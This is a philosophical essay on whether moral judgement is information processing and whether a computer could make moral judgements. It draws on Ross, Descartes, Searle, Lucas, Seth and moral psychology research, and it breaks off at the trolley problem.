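# Is moral judgement information processing, and could a computer make moral judgements?

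## What the question asks

A moral judgement is a verdict that something is morally right or wrong, good or bad, as distinct from a judgement of taste or prudence. People make moral judgements daily but can seldom say how they reach them. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what goes into them. Psychologists and computer scientists have joined the argument since the middle of the twentieth century, because many of them think of the mind as a system that processes information. If moral judgement is part of that processing, a computer might be able to make moral judgements too.

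A man promises to meet a friend for lunch. On the way he comes upon a road accident, stays to help a stranger, and never turns up. When the friend hears why, she concludes that he did the right thing. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) used a very similar example in *The Right and the Good*. He thought it plainly justified to break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident or help its victims.

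Before the friend reaches her verdict, she has to take in that there was a promise, that someone was hurt and that he could help, and she has to weigh the promise against the stranger's need. Her annoyance may give way to a warmer feeling, and she may become more willing to forgive him, or to stop at the next accident herself. Presumably she also understands what it is to wrong someone, because otherwise the matter would mean nothing to her.

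Philosophers disagree even about how the weighing works. Ross attributes to G. E. Moore the view that we approve of the broken promise because we think breaking it did more good than keeping it would have done. Ross thought instead that we recognise a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and think the duty to relieve distress more pressing in these circumstances. He argued that if keeping the promise and helping someone else would produce exactly equal amounts of good, most of us would not hesitate to keep the promise. A theory that counts only the good produced cannot explain why. So two people can agree that the man did right but reach that judgement by different reasoning.

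Three questions about this episode are easy to confuse. Does moral judgement involve processing information? Is it only information processing? Could a computer make moral judgements?

It is hard to deny that moral judgement involves information processing, because people's verdicts on an act change with what they know about it. The psychologist Bertram Malle has collected much of the evidence in *Moral Judgments* (2021). He separates four kinds of judgement: evaluations of something as good or bad, judgements of what a norm permits or forbids, judgements that an act was morally wrong, and blame. He finds that they draw on different information. Someone who sees one person shove another to the ground may rate the shove as bad almost at once, then change their mind on learning that it was meant to save the other person. A father who hurts his daughter has done nothing wrong if he is pulling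 sea-urchin spines out of her foot.

None of this shows that there is nothing more to judging. The friend's feelings, or her grasp of what wrongness is, might also be part of it. Settling that question wouldn't settle whether a computer could make moral judgements. A machine might have whatever else judgement needs. Even if judgement were only information processing, it could be a kind that no computer carries out, which is less odd than it sounds once the words are understood.

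### Moral verdicts and decisions that merely matter

Suppose a bank's software gives a woman a low credit score, and she loses her house because she can't get a loan. The score has moral consequences, and she may well ask whether it was fair. But the software estimated how likely she was to repay, without judging whether lending to her would be wrong.

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, complains that writers on machine ethics often use "moral judgment" for any morally significant judgement, including those that present systems make when they assign risk scores, diagnose disease or drive cars. Asking whether machines can make judgements of that sort amounts to asking whether anyone should trust them with the work. Sparks is interested in judgements with moral content, which are about what is right or good. Psychologists have had to make a similar distinction between judging and deciding.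 In the studies that Malle reviews, people give different patterns of answers when asked whether an act is permissible than when asked whether they would perform it.

Sparks requires still more. On this view, a person who took every moral question to be about maximising utility, and could not see that "right" means anything beyond that, would not be making moral judgements at all. One has to be able to wonder whether maximising utility would be right, an ability that Sparks connects with holding one's own motives at a distance. Ross would have agreed at least about the word, since he thought it quite implausible that "right" simply means productive of some result. But the condition seems too strong as a definition, because it would disqualify some people too. A doctrinaire utilitarian who says that the man was right to stop at the accident seems to be making a moral judgement, if a rather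 mechanical one. It is safer to require only that the verdict be given as a moral verdict. Good judges can also question their own standard, but that capacity may or may not turn out to be essential.

Making a moral judgement is also different from making a correct one, as Sparks insists too. If the friend had decided that a promise must be kept and the stranger could have waited, she would still have made a moral judgement, though a poor one. A credit score can be perfectly fair without containing any moral judgement.

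### What "information" means

In *Computation vs. Information Processing*, the most useful work on the vocabulary, the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Andrea Scarantino distinguish three senses of "information" that the sciences of the mind tend to mix up. Suppose the friend waiting in the restaurant gets the text message "Stuck at an accident, helping."

Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948, measured information by how improbable a signal is. A signal with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If one of two possible signals has a probability of 0.9999, it carries about 0.00014 bits, while the other, with a probability of 0.0001, carries about 13.3. This measure doesn't depend on what the signal means. A string of gibberish can carry more Shannon information than the word "avocado"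 if it is less expected, and a message about a haircut carries as much as an equally improbable message about an accident.

Natural information is the kind that smoke carries about fire, or certain spots about measles. It depends on a physical connection between the sign and what it signals. If the man finally arrives with blood on his sleeve, the blood carries natural information that someone was hurt. On the strict version of the idea, the connection must be a law of nature, so natural information cannot be false. If there is no fire, nothing carries the information that there is one. *Computation and information*, a later handbook chapter by Piccinini and Scarantino, also describes a looser version, on which a sign need only make what it signals more probable.

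Non-natural information is the kind of meaning that words have, and it can be false. In the philosopher Paul Grice's standard example, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor rings by mistake. The text message can also be false, since the man may be at home in bed. If he is, the friend who reads it and thinks "he was right to stop" has been misinformed, but she has still made a moral judgement. Any account of moral judgement as information processing therefore has to allow for content that can be false. Shannon's measure cannot supply such content, and neither can natural signs, at least on the strict version.

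Philosophers disagree about whether the verdict itself carries information about anything. Some hold that "he did right" reports a fact, others that it expresses an attitude. The modest claim, that moral judgement involves information processing, doesn't depend on settling that dispute, since what the friend learns about the promise and the accident is information either way.

### What computation is, and why it is something else

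A computation is the manipulation of states according to a rule that is sensitive only to certain differences between them, so different materials can carry it out. Brass wheels, beads on a wire and silicon chips can all do the same sum, because the rule for adding depends only on which digit is which. Piccinini and Scarantino contrast this with producing light, which can also be done in many ways but, unlike addition, must always result in a specific physical effect.

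Digital computation works on strings of digits, where a digit is any state that the machine can reliably distinguish from others. Analog computers work on continuously varying quantities. Brains may do something different from both, since they run on trains of electrical spikes. But the rate of the spikes seems to be mainly what matters, not what they are made of, so Piccinini and Scarantino count this as computation too, in a broad sense they call generic.

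Computation can occur without information. A computer can sort a list of made-up words alphabetically, just as it would a list of names, even though the made-up words represent nothing.

Something can process information without performing digital computation. One example is the component in a telephone that turns a digital recording into a continuous electrical signal. Piccinini and Scarantino concede that this is computation in the generic sense. They think all information processing is, because whether something carries information does not depend on what it is made of.

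Wajnerman Paz (2013), in *Modal Considerations on Information Processing and Computation in the Nervous System*, rejects even this concession. A state is informative because of its relation to something else, so states with no physical structure in common can carry the same information. A predator, for example, can detect the same prey by a scent or by a pattern of light. But its response to the scent may still depend on the exact chemistry, rather than only on abstract features that another material could reproduce. In that case the predator processes information, but not by a rule that beads or silicon could follow just as well.

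This is partly a dispute about definitions, and Piccinini and Scarantino themselves call it trivial that thinking involves computation in the generic sense. But the dispute reveals a gap in the argument that a computer could make moral judgements because moral judgement is information processing. The conclusion does not follow on the narrow reading of "computation", and on the broad reading it follows only if Wajnerman Paz is wrong. The doubt is strongest for whatever in judgement depends on the chemistry of a living body.

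### What "in principle" rules out

The question is whether a computer could make moral judgements in principle, and what current computers do doesn't settle that. Groff and Symons (2023) set aside the state of current technology and ask whether a machine could in principle make the kind of wise judgement calls that Aristotle expected of the *phronimos*, the person of practical wisdom.

The theory of computation gives "in principle" a fairly definite meaning. In 1936 Alan Turing showed how to design a single machine that can execute any program written in a suitable language. Ordinary computers are such machines until they run out of memory or time. Asking what a computer could do in principle means ignoring those shortages and the ignorance of programmers. Even then, most mathematical functions have no program that computes them. The best-known example is the function that specifies, for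 every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Piccinini and Scarantino also point out that a computer cannot cook a meal just by manipulating digits, although it can control the oven.

A computer might be unable in principle to make moral judgements because no program gives the verdicts that a competent judge would give. Or such a program might exist, but running it might no more be judging than calculating oven temperatures is cooking. An argument for one of these possibilities does not support the other, and the failures of existing machines establish neither. Success would be stronger evidence, since whatever a machine actually does it can do in principle, but people would first have to agree that the machine had made a judgement.

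### Descartes' two tests

The question is older than computers. In his 1637 *Discourse on the method*, Descartes imagined machines that looked like humans and copied human actions as closely as possible, and he proposed two tests that would still tell them from people.

One concerns language. Descartes thought a machine might utter words, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it, which even the dullest human being can do. He argued that having the right organs is not enough, because parrots can pronounce words but cannot show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent their own signs.

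Descartes's other test concerns action in general. A machine might do some things better than any of us, as a clock measures time better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action. He therefore thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

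Descartes' argument assumes that a machine needs a separate part for each job. Turing's machine is a counterexample, because one fixed mechanism can do any number of different jobs by reading different programs. This removes Descartes' reason for thinking that a machine couldn't pass the tests, but it doesn't show that one could.

Large language models have since made the language test seem much less reliable. These models are neural networks, webs of simple connected units, that engineers train to predict what comes next in text and then usually train further to act as assistants. If someone describes the missed lunch to one, it will give a verdict, offer reasons and answer objections.

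No machine yet copes with the full range of situations in a human life, so none has passed Descartes's test of action. Descartes treated failing either of his tests as evidence that a machine lacks reason. Passing would remove that evidence, but it would not show that the machine acts from knowledge. Whether a machine could make moral judgements also depends largely on what we require of a judge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if moral competence requires the capacity for evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models do not have it in that strong sense.

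Concern for others is not something that either test looks for. Descartes warned against confusing speech with the natural movements that express the passions, because machines can imitate those. A machine that wept at the roadside would have proved nothing to him; one that could discuss the accident would have. Many present-day critics of the idea of a judging machine have it the other way round, and are unimpressed by the talk and want to know about the feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio went so far as to charge Descartes with cutting reason off from the body. (The same part of the *Discourse* does say that the soul must be joined to the body more closely than a pilot to a ship, if there are to be sensations and appetites like ours.)

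### Influencing a judgement and being part of it

"Emotion matters to moral judgement" can mean two things. If the friend has been standing in the rain for an hour and her bad temper makes her harder on the man, emotion has a causal role, because it influences her judgement. Emotion has a constitutive role only if there is no moral judgement without it. In that case, a being with no emotions could say "he did wrong" but could not judge that he did.

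The causal and constitutive claims need different evidence. If making people angry in an experiment makes their verdicts harsher, that supports a causal role for emotion but is little evidence for or against the constitutive claim. Coffee may likewise improve a chess player's game without being part of chess. Even showing that humans cannot judge without emotion would not quite establish the constitutive claim, since humans cannot judge without oxygen either. Wajnerman Paz's use of "constitutive", in an argument about brains and computation, suggests the right standard. A feature is constitutive of a process if no system could carry out the process without it. A single clear case of someone judging without any emotion would therefore refute the constitutive claim, but the causal claim could still be true of everyone else.

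If emotion only influences human moral judgements, a computer without emotions might still make them, perhaps more coldly or more evenly than people do. But if emotion is part of what moral judgement is, such a computer cannot make moral judgements, however sensible its answers sound, and we would have to ask whether a computer could have emotions.

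## Whether thinking in general is information processing

If all thinking is a kind of computation, then moral thinking is too. Philosophers call the general view the computational theory of mind. Its supporters hold that reasoning, deciding and perceiving are computations, not just similar to them. They needn't think that brains are programmable, since most Turing machines are not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out.

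### Reasoning by shape

Turing's machine consists of an endless tape divided into cells and a device that reads one cell at a time. The device can write a symbol, erase one, or move left or right by one cell. Its next action depends only on the symbol it is reading and which of a finite number of states it is in, and a fixed table lists the action for each case. Turing arrived at this design by thinking about a person doing sums with pencil and paper. He argued that such a machine could carry out any step-by-step procedure on symbols that a person could.

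Valid inference often depends only on the shape of sentences, even in reasoning about a broken promise, which doesn't look much like doing sums. From "he made a promise and he stayed to help", anyone can infer "he stayed to help". A device can make the same inference without knowing what a promise is, by deleting everything up to and including the "and". If its input is true, its output will be too. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For one of them it found a simpler proof than the book's.

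In 1975 the philosopher Jerry Fodor built a theory of thought on this idea, proposing that people think in an inner language. To believe that the man wronged his friend is to have an inner sentence with that meaning, stored where it can guide reasoning and action as beliefs do. Reasoning is a series of operations on such sentences, triggered by their form. This would explain how a thought can have physical effects, since an inner sentence has a physical form that other parts of the brain can respond to. It would also explain why anyone who can think that the man wronged his friend can think that the friend wronged the man, since both sentences use the same inner words. Finally, it would explain how people can have moral thoughts that nobody has had before, since a finite vocabulary can produce endlessly many sentences.

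Fodor himself doubted that this could explain all thinking. The mental operations he described respond to the parts of a sentence and how they are arranged. But someone looking for the best explanation of a puzzling fact has to notice which of the many things she knows are relevant, and relevance is not a feature of any one sentence. He concluded that symbol processing might not explain such thinking, and that nobody had a good alternative. Some of his critics think computations can track relevance. Others think people manage with simpler rules of thumb than Fodor supposed.

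Neural networks offer a different model of thinking, one that doesn't use sentences. Each node has a numerical level of activity. It multiplies the activity of every node feeding into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and sets its own activity according to the total. Nobody writes the rules; instead, a learning procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts the connections. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that a network either handles structured thoughts, and so is just one way of building a symbol system, or fails to handle them, and so cannot explain human thinking. Supporters of networks have disputed both claims. The dispute has limited bearing on whether a computer could make moral judgements, since both sides think that the mind computes, and engineers ordinarily run neural networks on digital computers.

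### What a state does and what it consists of

Computation might explain how people get from one thought to another without explaining what makes something a thought. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state is the state it is because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. This view, called functionalism, avoids a difficulty for behaviourists, who tried to match each mental state with a typical pattern of behaviour. The friend's annoyance has no typical pattern, since it might lead her to leave the restaurant or to order the most expensive dessert, depending on what else she believes and wants.

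It also avoids a difficulty for the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam argued that a Martian made of silicon might be in pain although it has no neurons. If so, different materials can realise the same mental state, which philosophers call multiple realisability. If the relevant roles are also computational, then anything that runs the right program has the corresponding mental states, so a computer that runs the program for judging that the man did right is judging that he did right.

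That last supposition is separate from the rest. Fodor held that thinking is computation, but this did not commit him to the view that a belief is nothing more than its role. A functionalist, in turn, could think that some of the roles are not computational. Multiple realisability does not mean that any material will do, and it leaves open whether silicon can fill every role that matters.

### The simulation argument

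A more modest argument says nothing about what mental states are. It concerns only the verdicts that come out.

1. A person's verdict on an act results from physical processes in her brain and body, together with what reaches her from outside.
2. A computer can calculate how those processes unfold, closely enough that the remaining error matters no more than the brain's own random noise.
3. So there is a program that, given the same inputs in coded form, produces the same verdicts, or, where chance plays a part, produces each verdict equally often.
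4. So no moral verdict that a person can reach is out of reach for a computer.

Descartes would have rejected the argument's starting point, since he thought that reason belongs to an immaterial mind. Most people who doubt the argument today doubt its claim about physics. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes the modest thesis that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute from the bold thesis that it can compute anything that a physical system does. The simulation argument needs something close to the bold thesis. Seth finds that thesis unconvincing because brains involve continuous quantities, chance and perhaps chaos (in which tiny differences grow into large ones), which digital computers can only approximate. He accepts that a computer can simulate any mechanism, but warns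 that the simulation may be wildly inaccurate.

An approximate simulation of the friend's brain is probably good enough. A cup of coffee changes her brain far more than a small rounding error would, and after drinking one she would normally still think the man was right to stop. If she is so undecided that a rounding error could change her verdict, the simulation might disagree with her on a given occasion, but it would still give a verdict that she might easily have given. To defeat the argument, a critic would need a process in the brain that affects verdicts and that no computer can even approximate, and nobody has found one.

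A list could match a person's verdicts more simply than a simulation could. A human life is finite, so a long enough list could contain everything that someone ever says. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* attributes a version of this point to Boyer (1983), and reports the philosopher J. R. Lucas's answer that the issue is what a person could do, not what she does before she dies. A simulation captures what she could do better than the list does, because it would also give verdicts on accidents that never happened.

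The list is still a useful warning that looking up an answer isn't judging, even if a judge would have given the same answer. Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 against Turing's proposal to treat a machine as intelligent if it can pass for human in conversation. He described possible machines that would pass without coming close to thought. A simulation of the friend's brain is a much better candidate than a list, because it reproduces the intermediate steps as well as the outcome. The simulation argument leaves open whether running it would be judging.

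Being able to simulate a brain also wouldn't show that brains compute, just as simulating clouds doesn't show that clouds compute. It wouldn't settle the debate about codifiability either, because a program that tracks every neuron need not contain any moral principle that someone could state. And the simulation's moral judgements could be bad, since a faithful simulation of a bigot would be bigoted.

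### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass in sheets of Chinese symbols, and he uses a rule book in English to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands nothing of the story. If the story were about the missed lunch, he might pass back the Chinese for "he did the right thing" without having judged anybody.

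The usual answer is that Searle is only one component of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he argues that since he still would not understand Chinese, no part of him would.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a part of a person can have a property that the person lacks. A man's heart is a pump, for example, although the man isn't. In the same way, the memorised program might understand Chinese although the man who carries it out does not. Searle objects more convincingly that his opponents' only reason for believing it does is that the answers are good, when the question was whether good answers are enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* calls the debate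 inconclusive at best, which seems fair.

Searle also considers a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is more or less the program in the simulation argument. He imagines the man in the room producing Chinese answers by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse. He thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce only the formal pattern of the firings, not the brain tissue's power to produce understanding. He says that expecting a simulation of understanding to understand confuses simulation with duplication, since a simulated rainstorm gets nobody wet and a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood.

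But some simulations do duplicate what they simulate. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. So the question depends largely on whether judging is more like raining or more like adding, which the analogy with rain can't settle. Searle would say that even the calculator doesn't add in the sense that people do, because it doesn't understand the "4" on its display.

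Searle may be right about that, but then the best reply is to give the machine more than a program. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on its causal links to the world outside the thinker's head. On that view, a computer with cameras, limbs and a history of dealings with people might mean something by "promise", even though the same program running in a sealed box would not. Searle objected that the signals from a camera would just be more meaningless symbols to the man in the room. They would be, but the objection assumes that the links themselves don't help to supply the meaning, which is the point in dispute. He was right that this reply gives up the claim that a program by itself is sufficient, but a computer might still be able to make moral judgements if that claim is false.

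Searle held that machines can think, because he took brains to be machines that do. He regarded it as an empirical question whether something made of different material could think too. He also treated love, pain and thinking alike, so he gave no special reason to doubt that a machine could have emotions.

He did raise a difficulty for anyone trying to settle the matter by calling thought "information processing". If the phrase implies that the information means something to whoever processes it, the computer in his example doesn't process information. Otherwise, stomachs and hurricanes process information too, and we learn very little from the fact that brains and computers both do so.

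### Does everything compute?

Searle later claimed that the wall of a room runs any program, because some pattern in the motion of its molecules will match the program's steps. Putnam, who had by then turned against his own theory, gave a proof along these lines in 1988. Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A. We can divide a minute of the wall's existence into three intervals and note the wall's exact physical condition in each. If we count the wall as being in state A whenever it is in the first or third condition, and in state B when it is in the second, then under that description the wall has run the program. If this kind of matching were enough to run a program, a wall could run the program for moral judgement, and it would be no discovery that people run it.

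Computationalists answer that a system runs a program only if it would also have followed that program given different inputs. If the friend had learned that the man simply forgot about lunch, she would have reached a different verdict, and so would any system running the same program. Nothing about the wall guarantees this, since the matching covered only the states that the wall actually went through. David Chalmers and Jack Copeland replied to Putnam in roughly this way. Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski add that a computing system must have parts whose function is to compute, which excludes walls and hurricanes.

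Without that extra requirement, every physical object may still compute something, if only something trivial. This wouldn't undermine the computational theory, which would be empty only if nearly everything computed nearly everything. Putnam's proof doesn't show this when an object must match a computation's causal structure as well as its sequence of states.

### The steam engine's governor

Other critics accept that computation is a definite kind of process but doubt that thinking is an example of it. In 1995 Tim van Gelder offered an alternative model, the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the steam valve, and as it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. A computational device could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing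 it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. In Watt's governor, the arms and the engine influence each other continuously rather than in separate steps, and differential equations describe how. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might work like this, with brain, body and surroundings continuously influencing one another.

William Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the governor does contain a representation. The angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, and the valve responds to the speed through the angle. Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, thinks the governor is too simple an example to base so much on. He proposes a better model, the MONIAC, a computer that works by moving water. It changes continuously, as van Gelder wanted, but is still a computer.

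Van Gelder and Robert Port also objected that thinking takes place in continuous time, whereas a Turing machine moves in separate steps of no specified duration. But the voltages in an ordinary computer also change continuously, and programmers find it useful to describe them as steps. If timing matters, a theorist can add durations to a computational model. A digital computer can also approximate the solutions to differential equations, so even if van Gelder was right about how the friend reaches her verdict, the simulation argument still applies to the verdict.

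Supporters of embodied cognition also object that computationalists treat the mind as manipulating symbols in isolation, when much of what we call thinking consists of a body dealing with its environment. Computationalists reply that their models can include senses, limbs and surroundings. This seems right, but a living body may still be essential to some mental states.

Moral judgement is in any case an awkward example for the embodied and dynamical views. The governor works because it is connected to the engine, but the friend in the restaurant has no contact with the accident she is judging. She knows of it only from a message that may be false, and she could equally well judge a character in a novel. It is hard to see how she could do this without some inner state that stands for the absent promise and stranger. A bystander who winces as a blow lands might fit the dynamical account much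 better.

### The argument from Gödel

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic fails to prove some arithmetical truth. For any such system S, he showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". If S proved this sentence, the sentence would be false. So if S proves only truths, it doesn't prove the sentence, which is therefore true.

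Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, machines and Gödel* that a machine can't be an adequate model of the human mind. He reasoned that a machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system, so there is a true sentence that it cannot produce but that we can see is true. Adding that sentence to the machine doesn't help, because there will be another true sentence that the enlarged machine cannot produce. The physicist Roger Penrose later revived the argument and inferred from it that consciousness depends on quantum processes.

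But we can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. To conclude that we outdo a machine that is supposed to match us, we would have to know that our own reasoning is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves only by mistake, since they drop a contradiction when they notice it. That may be so, but it is far from a proof that our reasoning is consistent. Paul Benacerraf pointed out that we might be machines too complicated for us to work out which sentence is ours. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert, but this doesn't show that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind than the rest of us.

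Logicians have mostly sided with the critics. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, gives a formal refutation, which includes a proof that Lucas's position leads to an inconsistent arithmetic. Even if Lucas were right, the truth that the machine could not prove would be one of arithmetic, and nobody has found a moral verdict that a machine cannot reach in the same way. His argument also requires a reasoner who is reliably consistent, and most people would not say that their moral opinions are. Penrose's version could matter more, because if he were right that the brain relies on physics that no computer can calculate, the simulation argument would fail.

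### Biological naturalism

The liveliest recent dispute is about consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state such as pain. In the paper already mentioned, Seth defends biological naturalism, by which he means that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* has now published 50 commentaries on the paper, together with a response from Seth.

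Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. In one popular argument for this view, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that have exactly the same inputs and outputs, so her behaviour never changes. It seems odd that her consciousness would fade while she went on talking as before, so it seems that silicon can support consciousness too. Seth, following Block, objects that this begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, it would fade.

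Seth also doubts that such silicon parts are possible. Neurons communicate partly through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical spikes may protect the cell from a build-up of damaging chemicals, in which case its signalling also helps keep it alive. Engineers deliberately keep a computer's program separate from its hardware. Brains evolved with no need for that separation, and Seth thinks we may be unable to separate what a brain does from what it is.

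Several of the replies accept Seth's doubts about computation but not his alternative. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely on the idea that the brain is fundamentally a prediction machine. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If that is right, a machine might have them without being alive. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), is not persuaded by the suggestion that consciousness requires some sophisticated kind of functioning that computers can never achieve. The suggestion does look speculative, since fast digital machines are good at approximating continuous and parallel processes.

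But refuting biological naturalism would not establish that computers can be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports Seth as emphasising that his opponents make a claim about what is sufficient for consciousness, while he makes one about what is necessary. Both claims could be false, because consciousness might need something besides computation that living things and some machines can both have. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) proposes a truce in which biology would guide researchers to the kinds of information processing that matter for consciousness. Computationalists could readily accept this. For now the two sides largely agree on the facts about existing systems. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they disagree about what consciousness is.

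Seth's claims about consciousness are not directly about thinking. He treats intelligence as a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence. He says that computers do play chess, even if they don't understand it as humans do. He mentions the possibility that some forms of intelligence can't be simulated, but he doesn't base his argument on it. So a reader could accept everything he says about consciousness and still think that a computer can reach a verdict by reasoning from the facts about a promise and an accident.

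### Where moral judgement is more exposed than other thinking

Most of these objections, if sound, would apply as much to doing the accounts as to moral judgement. If the Chinese room shows that no program can understand anything, then no program understands "wrong" or "invoice". Fodor's worry about relevance applies somewhat more to moral judgement, because someone doing the accounts usually knows in advance which figures matter, whereas almost any fact might bear on whether a man was right to miss lunch.

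Biological naturalism would count against computers making moral judgements in particular if judging an act wrong requires consciousness and playing chess does not. Some philosophers argue that moral judgement does require consciousness, using the example of a "moral zombie" that gives all the right verdicts but feels nothing.

The embodied objection would also be stronger here if feeling is part of moral judgement and requires a living body. Some computationalists can't dismiss this, because they never meant their theory to cover feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Harnish (2002) for the position that only cognition is computation and emotional processes are not. Others have been more ambitious, and researchers were already writing computer simulations of emotion in the early 1960s. But on the restricted theory, even if all thinking is computation, moral judgement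 is more than computation if emotion is a constitutive part of it.

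## How a description of an act becomes a verdict

If moral judgement is a computation, we should be able to specify which one. Psychologists have made several proposals, and Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, sorts them by two questions: what information people use, and what they do with it. Most theories address only one. A theory can list everything that affects a verdict without explaining how the mind combines it, or contrast gut feeling with reasoning without specifying what information either one uses.

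### What goes in

Much of the information that matters is about the agent's mind. In an experiment published in 2008, the psychologist Fiery Cushman had people read about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class with a partner. He varied separately whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed that the welding would do so, and whether it did. People judged how wrong her action was by what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all by whether anyone got burnt. How much they blamed her also depended on the burn. Similarly, a driver who backs carelessly out of a parking space gets more blame if he happens to hit somebody. Even eight-month-old babies prefer a character who tries to help over one who tries to harm.

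Guglielmo favours a theory of blame, developed with Malle and Andrew Monroe, that is practically a flow chart. Someone notices that something bad has happened and asks whether a person caused it. If so, she asks whether he did it intentionally. If he did, she considers his reasons. If he didn't, she considers whether he should have prevented it and whether he could have. The friend in the restaurant has been left sitting alone, the man caused this, and he stayed away on purpose, so her judgement depends on his reason, which is a good one. If he had forgotten about lunch, she would have skipped his reasons and asked whether he should and could have remembered, for example by writing it down.

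In experiments where people can ask for information about a bad event, they ask for it in roughly this order, even under strong time pressure. Malle reports that people can blame someone within about 1.6 seconds and revise their blame within about 2.5 seconds of learning something new.

### When the verdict comes first

In the flow chart, people establish the facts and then blame. Some psychologists think that people often blame first and then judge the facts to fit. Mark Alicke told people about a man who has a car accident while hurrying home to hide something. They rated the man as more of a cause of the accident if he wanted to hide cocaine than if he wanted to hide a gift. Alicke thinks people dislike the man with the cocaine, want to blame him, and exaggerate his part in the accident to justify doing so.

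The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a similar effect on judgements of intention. He told people about a chief executive who adopts a programme to raise profits, knowing it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care at all about the harm. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and the executive was just as indifferent, most said he did not help it intentionally. Knobe thinks this is because our ideas of good and bad are built into the concept of doing something intentionally, not because people are justifying a verdict they had already reached.

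If Alicke or Knobe is right, the flow chart needs some arrows from later steps back to earlier ones. Judging would still be information processing, since programs often feed a result back into an earlier step. But it would suggest that people do not always settle the facts impartially before they condemn.

Guglielmo thinks most of the evidence has a more innocent explanation. People may reasonably suspect that a man with cocaine to hide is a more reckless driver. In related studies, a man kills an intruder who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. People blame him more if it was the boyfriend, but mainly because they think he was more negligent. They may think he could have guessed who it was. Across four studies, the outcome affected blame much more through judgements of negligence than directly (an average correlation of 0.42 against 0.17), and the direct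 effect was statistically significant in only one of them.

The executive's indifference to doing harm reveals more about him than indifference to doing good would, because we expect people to avoid harm. When researchers made the harming executive more reluctant and the helping one keener, people judged the two side effects equally intentional. Knobe's own results also suggest that the badness of a side effect isn't quite what matters. In one version, the side effect was either breaking a Nazi law or complying with it. About 81% of people said the executive broke the law intentionally, but only 30% said he complied with it intentionally, even though breaking it was the good outcome.

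So people treat norm-breaking as a clue to what someone wanted, which is often sensible. Some people probably also distort the facts, especially about what a person could have foreseen, because those facts are easy to make up. To show that dislike comes first and distorts later inferences, researchers would have to measure people's earliest reactions and then track each inference that follows. Malle does not think existing studies have done this decisively.

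### The shape of an act

The best-known puzzle about moral verdicts comes from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, you are standing above the track beside a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. Most people would divert the trolley, but few think it right to push the man. In both cases you would knowingly cause one death to prevent five, so the inputs considered so far don't explain the difference.

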